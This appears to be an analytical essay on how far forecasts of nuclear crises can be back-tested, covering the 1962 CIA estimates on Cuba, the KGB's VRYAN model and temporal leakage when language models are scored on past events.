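American intelligence agencies made several judgements in the summer of 1962 that a scorer can check. In *The Situation and Prospects in Cuba*, an estimate of 1 August, they thought the Soviet bloc was unlikely to station combat units of any kind on the island. By 19 September they could see a large military build-up, and in that day's estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), they wrote that its main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government. They thought medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would give Moscow considerable military advantages, but that deploying them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they understood it. They thought a submarine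 base was more likely.

The National Security Archive (2013) has published Soviet documents on the decision in translation. The General Staff presented its plan, which included missiles, to the ruling Presidium on 24 May, and the leadership approved it on 10 June. The decision was seven weeks old at the time of the August estimate and more than three months old in September.

| American belief | Soviet record |
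|---|---|
| August: combat units in Cuba are unlikely | Almost 43,000 troops were there in late October |
| September: medium-range missiles would be incompatible with Soviet policy | The leadership had approved them in June, and the first warheads arrived on 4 October |
| October: warheads for the missiles are probably in Cuba | Correct, although American intelligence never detected one |
| October: tactical nuclear warheads are absent, or Soviet forces would not use them | There were 98, for cruise missiles, short-range rockets and bombers |

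The analysts gave no figures, so a scorer has to supply them. If "incompatible" meant a 5 per cent chance of missiles, the forecast scores 0.90, close to the worst possible. The CIA's director, John McCone, was more worried. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, from JFK: The Last Speech, he cabled from France on 16 September that the agency must study the possibility that the Soviets would secretly bring in several medium-range missiles. If he thought the chance was 40 per cent, he scores 0.36, and the case favours his view of Khrushchev over his analysts' by 8 to 1. A fair test would include all of McCone's other warnings, especially any that proved false.

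The analysts inferred that Soviet leaders knew an offensive base might provoke American intervention. They were right that Washington would react strongly, but wrong to think that this would stop Khrushchev. They also relied on "Soviet practice to date", which is close to the simplest baseline of predicting that an opponent will do what he has done before. Their model of Soviet caution therefore added little to that baseline on the most important question, whether Khrushchev would build the base.

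The row on tactical weapons shows that the historical record used to score a back-test can be wrong. As early as 25 October, American photographs showed a short-range Luna launcher, which could fire nuclear or conventional warheads. Analysts also mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. On 2 November the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Maxwell Taylor, told President Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days even without a nuclear explosion. Scholars learned of the tactical warheads only in January 1992, when the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov revealed them at a conference in Havana. A back-test run in 1990 would therefore have counted the belief that Cuba had no tactical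 nuclear warheads as correct.

The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet commanders would in all likelihood have used their nuclear weapons against an invasion of Cuba. Gribkov and other veterans recalled that the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had given commanders oral permission before they left for Cuba. A written version survives, but he never signed it. On 22 October Malinovsky told the commander in Cuba to prepare to repel an invasion without the nuclear warheads, and on 27 October Moscow categorically forbade their use without its order. The Archive reads this ban as indirect evidence that the commanders had believed they were free to use the weapons. It may equally show that they were not free to do so by then. Of the questions in the table, this was the one American planners most needed answered, but it can't be settled from the Soviet record because the invasion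 never happened.

### How little a hundred quiet crises can prove

Cuba is at least informative about deployments. For nuclear attack itself, every case in the record has the same outcome. Take one model that gives a 0.1 per cent chance of attack in each crisis and another that gives 1 per cent. After 100 crises without an attack, the likelihood ratio between them is

(0.999 / 0.99)^100 ≈ 2.5

An analyst who initially thought the two models equally credible would now give the first a probability of about 71 per cent. Although the models' estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ tenfold, the analyst would need about 330 quiet crises to favour the first model by 20 to 1.

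A related calculation gives an upper bound on the risk when no event has been observed. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a bound of about 3/n. After 100 crises without an event, the risk per crisis could still be 3 per cent, and lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 such crises.

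Past false alarms are also too few to show that a warning program is reliable. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. A new program that handled all 147 correctly could still give false warnings in 2 per cent of such events. If conferences continued at the 1979 pace, that would mean about three false warnings every two years.

These figures assume that the cases are comparable and independent. If only ten of the 100 crises were between two nuclear-armed states with their forces on alert, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.1 and the upper bound rises to about 26 per cent. Adding disputes over fishing rights would increase n but wouldn't help choose between the models, because nobody expected those disputes to end in a nuclear attack. The serious crises aren't independent either. Khrushchev led the Soviet Union through both the Berlin crisis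 and the Cuban missile crisis, so treating them as separate trials partly counts his caution twice.

The record is also subject to survivorship bias. A nuclear war might leave nobody able to study it, so surviving analysts would tend to find a past without nuclear war, however high the risk had been. If half of all nuclear attacks would leave no analysts, correcting for this bias lowers the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.6, and if all of them would, it lowers the ratio to 1. The correction is disputable because a higher risk would also have made it less likely that any analysts survived. An analyst who counts their own survival as evidence gets a ratio of 2.5 again.

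Paleka and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with a time traveller from 2035 who asks a forecaster whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller couldn't yet grade the forecast. Similarly, a forecaster who realises that someone is testing him decades later on whether the Cuban crisis destroyed civilisation can infer that it didn't, without knowing anything about Khrushchev.

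Hindsight affects the model as well as the cases. A modeller today knows which indicators preceded the missiles in Cuba and will tend to include them. Some indicators will also fit past crises by luck. If each of the KGB's 292 indicators had an even chance of matching the outcome of any one crisis, the chance that at least one matched all of ten crises would be about 25 per cent. Modellers can guard against this by choosing indicators on one set of crises and testing them on another, but ten crises are hardly enough for either step.

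### A threshold that VRYAN never reached

VRYAN predicted an American attack only when its score fell below 40, the KGB's danger line, and the lowest known score is 45. A rival model that rejected the KGB's premise altogether would also have predicted no attack for every month on record. The likelihood ratio between the two models is therefore 1, and the absence of an attack in the 1980s neither supports nor refutes VRYAN.

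The KGB could have tested the premise on smaller events. If growing superiority tempted American leaders to attack, they should have begun preparing as the score fell. In 1981, analysts in Moscow could have recorded the probability that the United States would disperse its bombers within six months, or put more than its usual third of strategic forces on permanent alert, and later checked whether it did. They would also have needed forecasts from a rival model, such as Andropov's idea that Washington wanted superiority only for coercion.

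Both ideas predicted new American weapons, so changes in alert levels would have distinguished them much better. Suppose the KGB's model gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher alert level in each of eight half-years and the rival gave 10 per cent. If the level never rose, the KGB's model would score 0.36 and the rival 0.01. If the half-years were independent, the likelihood ratio would be (0.9/0.4)^8, or about 660 to 1 in favour of the rival. Analysts could learn far more from four years of predictions about alert levels than from 100 crises without a nuclear attack.

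A defender of VRYAN might reply that a president planning a surprise attack would not raise his alert level. If so, the premise has no observable consequences until the score passes 40, and the Politburo should have known that when it read the monthly figure.

American analysts could have tested Soviet behavior in the same way, by estimating how likely costly measures would be if the fear was real and how likely they would be if the talk of war was propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board lists several such measures, including the recall of reservists, longer military service and the end of many draft deferments. Nobody appears to have assigned probabilities to them in advance.

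### Language models and remembered outcomes

A back-test depends on removing later information, which is very hard to do with a language model. Its training text includes many accounts of how the Cuban missile crisis ended, so even if an analyst gives it only documents from September 1962, its output can still reflect the outcome. Researchers call this problem temporal leakage.

The obvious remedy, telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date, works only partly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 when answering more than 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions were resolved before the end of every model's training data, and the rest afterwards. If the instruction had worked fully, the models would have done equally well on both groups. It closed 48 per cent of the gap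 overall, but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem. More than 98 per cent of it did not refer to later events, yet the gap remained, and it was larger for models trained to reason at length. In one comparison on questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended earlier. On questions whose answers came too late for either model's training data, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead.

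Remembered outcomes may not explain all of that difference. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that a model also has better background knowledge of the months just before its training data end. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, a pattern that auditors usually attribute to leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that an auditor cannot distinguish remembered outcomes from better background knowledge using scores alone. The auditor needs evidence from outside the test, such as a reliable training cutoff at which to look for a sudden jump in scores, or a comparable model that cannot have seen the outcomes.

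They also derive how much a partial memory helps. Let b be the Brier score the model would have earned honestly, and let leaked information move its forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The score then improves by

b × w × (2 − w)

For Cuba, a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of missiles, made without memory of the outcome, would score 0.81. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 55 per cent, the score drops to 0.20, which achieves three quarters of the possible improvement. A forecast of 90 per cent made without memory would have scored 0.01, leaving almost no room for improvement. Leakage therefore improves a model's score most on surprises such as Cuba, which are the cases most likely to expose a bad model of the opponent.

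To check the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same material, including news-style documents about forecasting questions, but included the outcomes for only one copy. Including them improved the Brier score by about 0.01 with one document per question, 0.04 with sixteen and 0.06 with 64, though the gain on the hardest questions was smaller than the formula predicts. The Cuban crisis surely appears in far more than 64 documents in any large training set. Zhang and Stadie also audited current models on recent events and found one significant sign of leakage, in GPT-5.5, but their tests of several other models could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

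Search tools can also let later knowledge into a test. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited results to dates before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only later. A search of newspapers from the summer of 1962 could likewise favour the articles that turned out to matter. Even a hand-picked file of declassified papers has this fault, since archivists chose many of them because the crisis became famous.

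### Attempted cures

Disguising a past crisis makes it harder for a model to recall the outcome. Jensen and colleagues took situations partly from the ICB and MID data and rewrote each one so that it no longer described a particular historical event. The rewritten situations therefore had no known outcomes to score the models against. A lighter disguise, such as describing the Cuban missile crisis as a standoff between two unnamed superpowers over an island, would keep the known outcome, but a model could probably still identify the crisis.

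Other researchers try to catch leaked knowledge as the model uses it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that splits a forecast's explanation into claims, dates each one and bases the final forecast only on those it can verify. Zhang and Stadie's *TEMPO* (2026) instead describes a training method that generates a group of answers to each question and rewards accuracy only if none of them contains a claim from after the cutoff date. Otherwise, it rewards answers only for having fewer such claims. Training reduced leakage from 2–13 per cent to 0.6–3.7 per cent on questions about share prices, athletes' salaries and court cases. However, this measure covers only claims that the model writes down, and Li and colleagues found that leaked knowledge can influence a forecast even when the explanation contains none.

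A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text written before a cutoff date. For *DatedGPT* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues built twelve small models, each trained on data ending in a different year from 2013 to 2024. In a test of predicting share prices from news headlines, the model whose training data covered the test period did significantly better than models whose data ended before it. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) includes a model limited to text from 1999 and earlier, and acknowledges that such limits reduce performance.

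It is also hard to keep later information out of a collection of old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. The developers filtered out documents that seemed anachronistic, but the model still picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Someone could try to build a similar model with text that ends in September 1962, but it would be much weaker than the models a defence ministry would use today, so its score would reveal little about how those models would perform.

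The most reliable method is to wait for new events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tests models on a conflict that began after all of them had finished training. Analysts should still leave a margin between a model's stated cutoff and the test events, since Paleka and colleagues found signs that models have some knowledge from after their stated cutoffs. The method's main drawback is that each new conflict adds only one case.

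### What current conflict forecasts measure

Recent tests of geopolitical forecasting define "escalation" as something far from nuclear war. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) counts a conflict as escalating if deaths over the next 14 days exceed 130 per cent of the recent two-week level. Its main test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, of which 21 per cent escalated. A useful model has to do better than a forecaster who says 21 per cent every time, who would have a Brier score of 0.17, and one who always says no, who would be right 79 per cent of the time.

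*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports results for 660 cases in which models received no evidence beyond what they had learned in training. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little coverage. It caught all 53 escalations, but only 25 per cent of its warnings were correct, the same as the rate of escalation in those cases. It still scored higher than GPT-4o, by 0.40 to 0.32, on F1, a common measure that combines the share of events caught with the share of warnings that are correct. In four heavily covered countries, GPT-4o missed every escalation. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

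Li and colleagues tested more recent models in 2026, but on questions across all subjects whose outcomes the models could not have seen, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.21 and DeepSeek 0.23. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The instruction to ignore everything since the start of 2023 may have worsened their scores.

Even an excellent score on these tests would be weak evidence of how a program would perform in a nuclear crisis. The 310 cases include about 65 escalations, enough to tell a good forecaster from a bad one, but there are no past nuclear attacks between nuclear-armed states to test against. A program might also predict deaths over the next two weeks quite well from deaths over the last two, without representing what any leader wants. Ukraine is in the test, and Russia has nuclear weapons, but programs are tested on how many people will die there, not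 on what would lead Moscow to use those weapons.

Advice in a crisis also depends on comparing actions. A president wants to know what the opponent will do if he invades and what it will do if he waits, but historical records can show only the response to the action he took. Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba, and a model can correctly predict everything that followed while being badly wrong about what would have happened if he had invaded.
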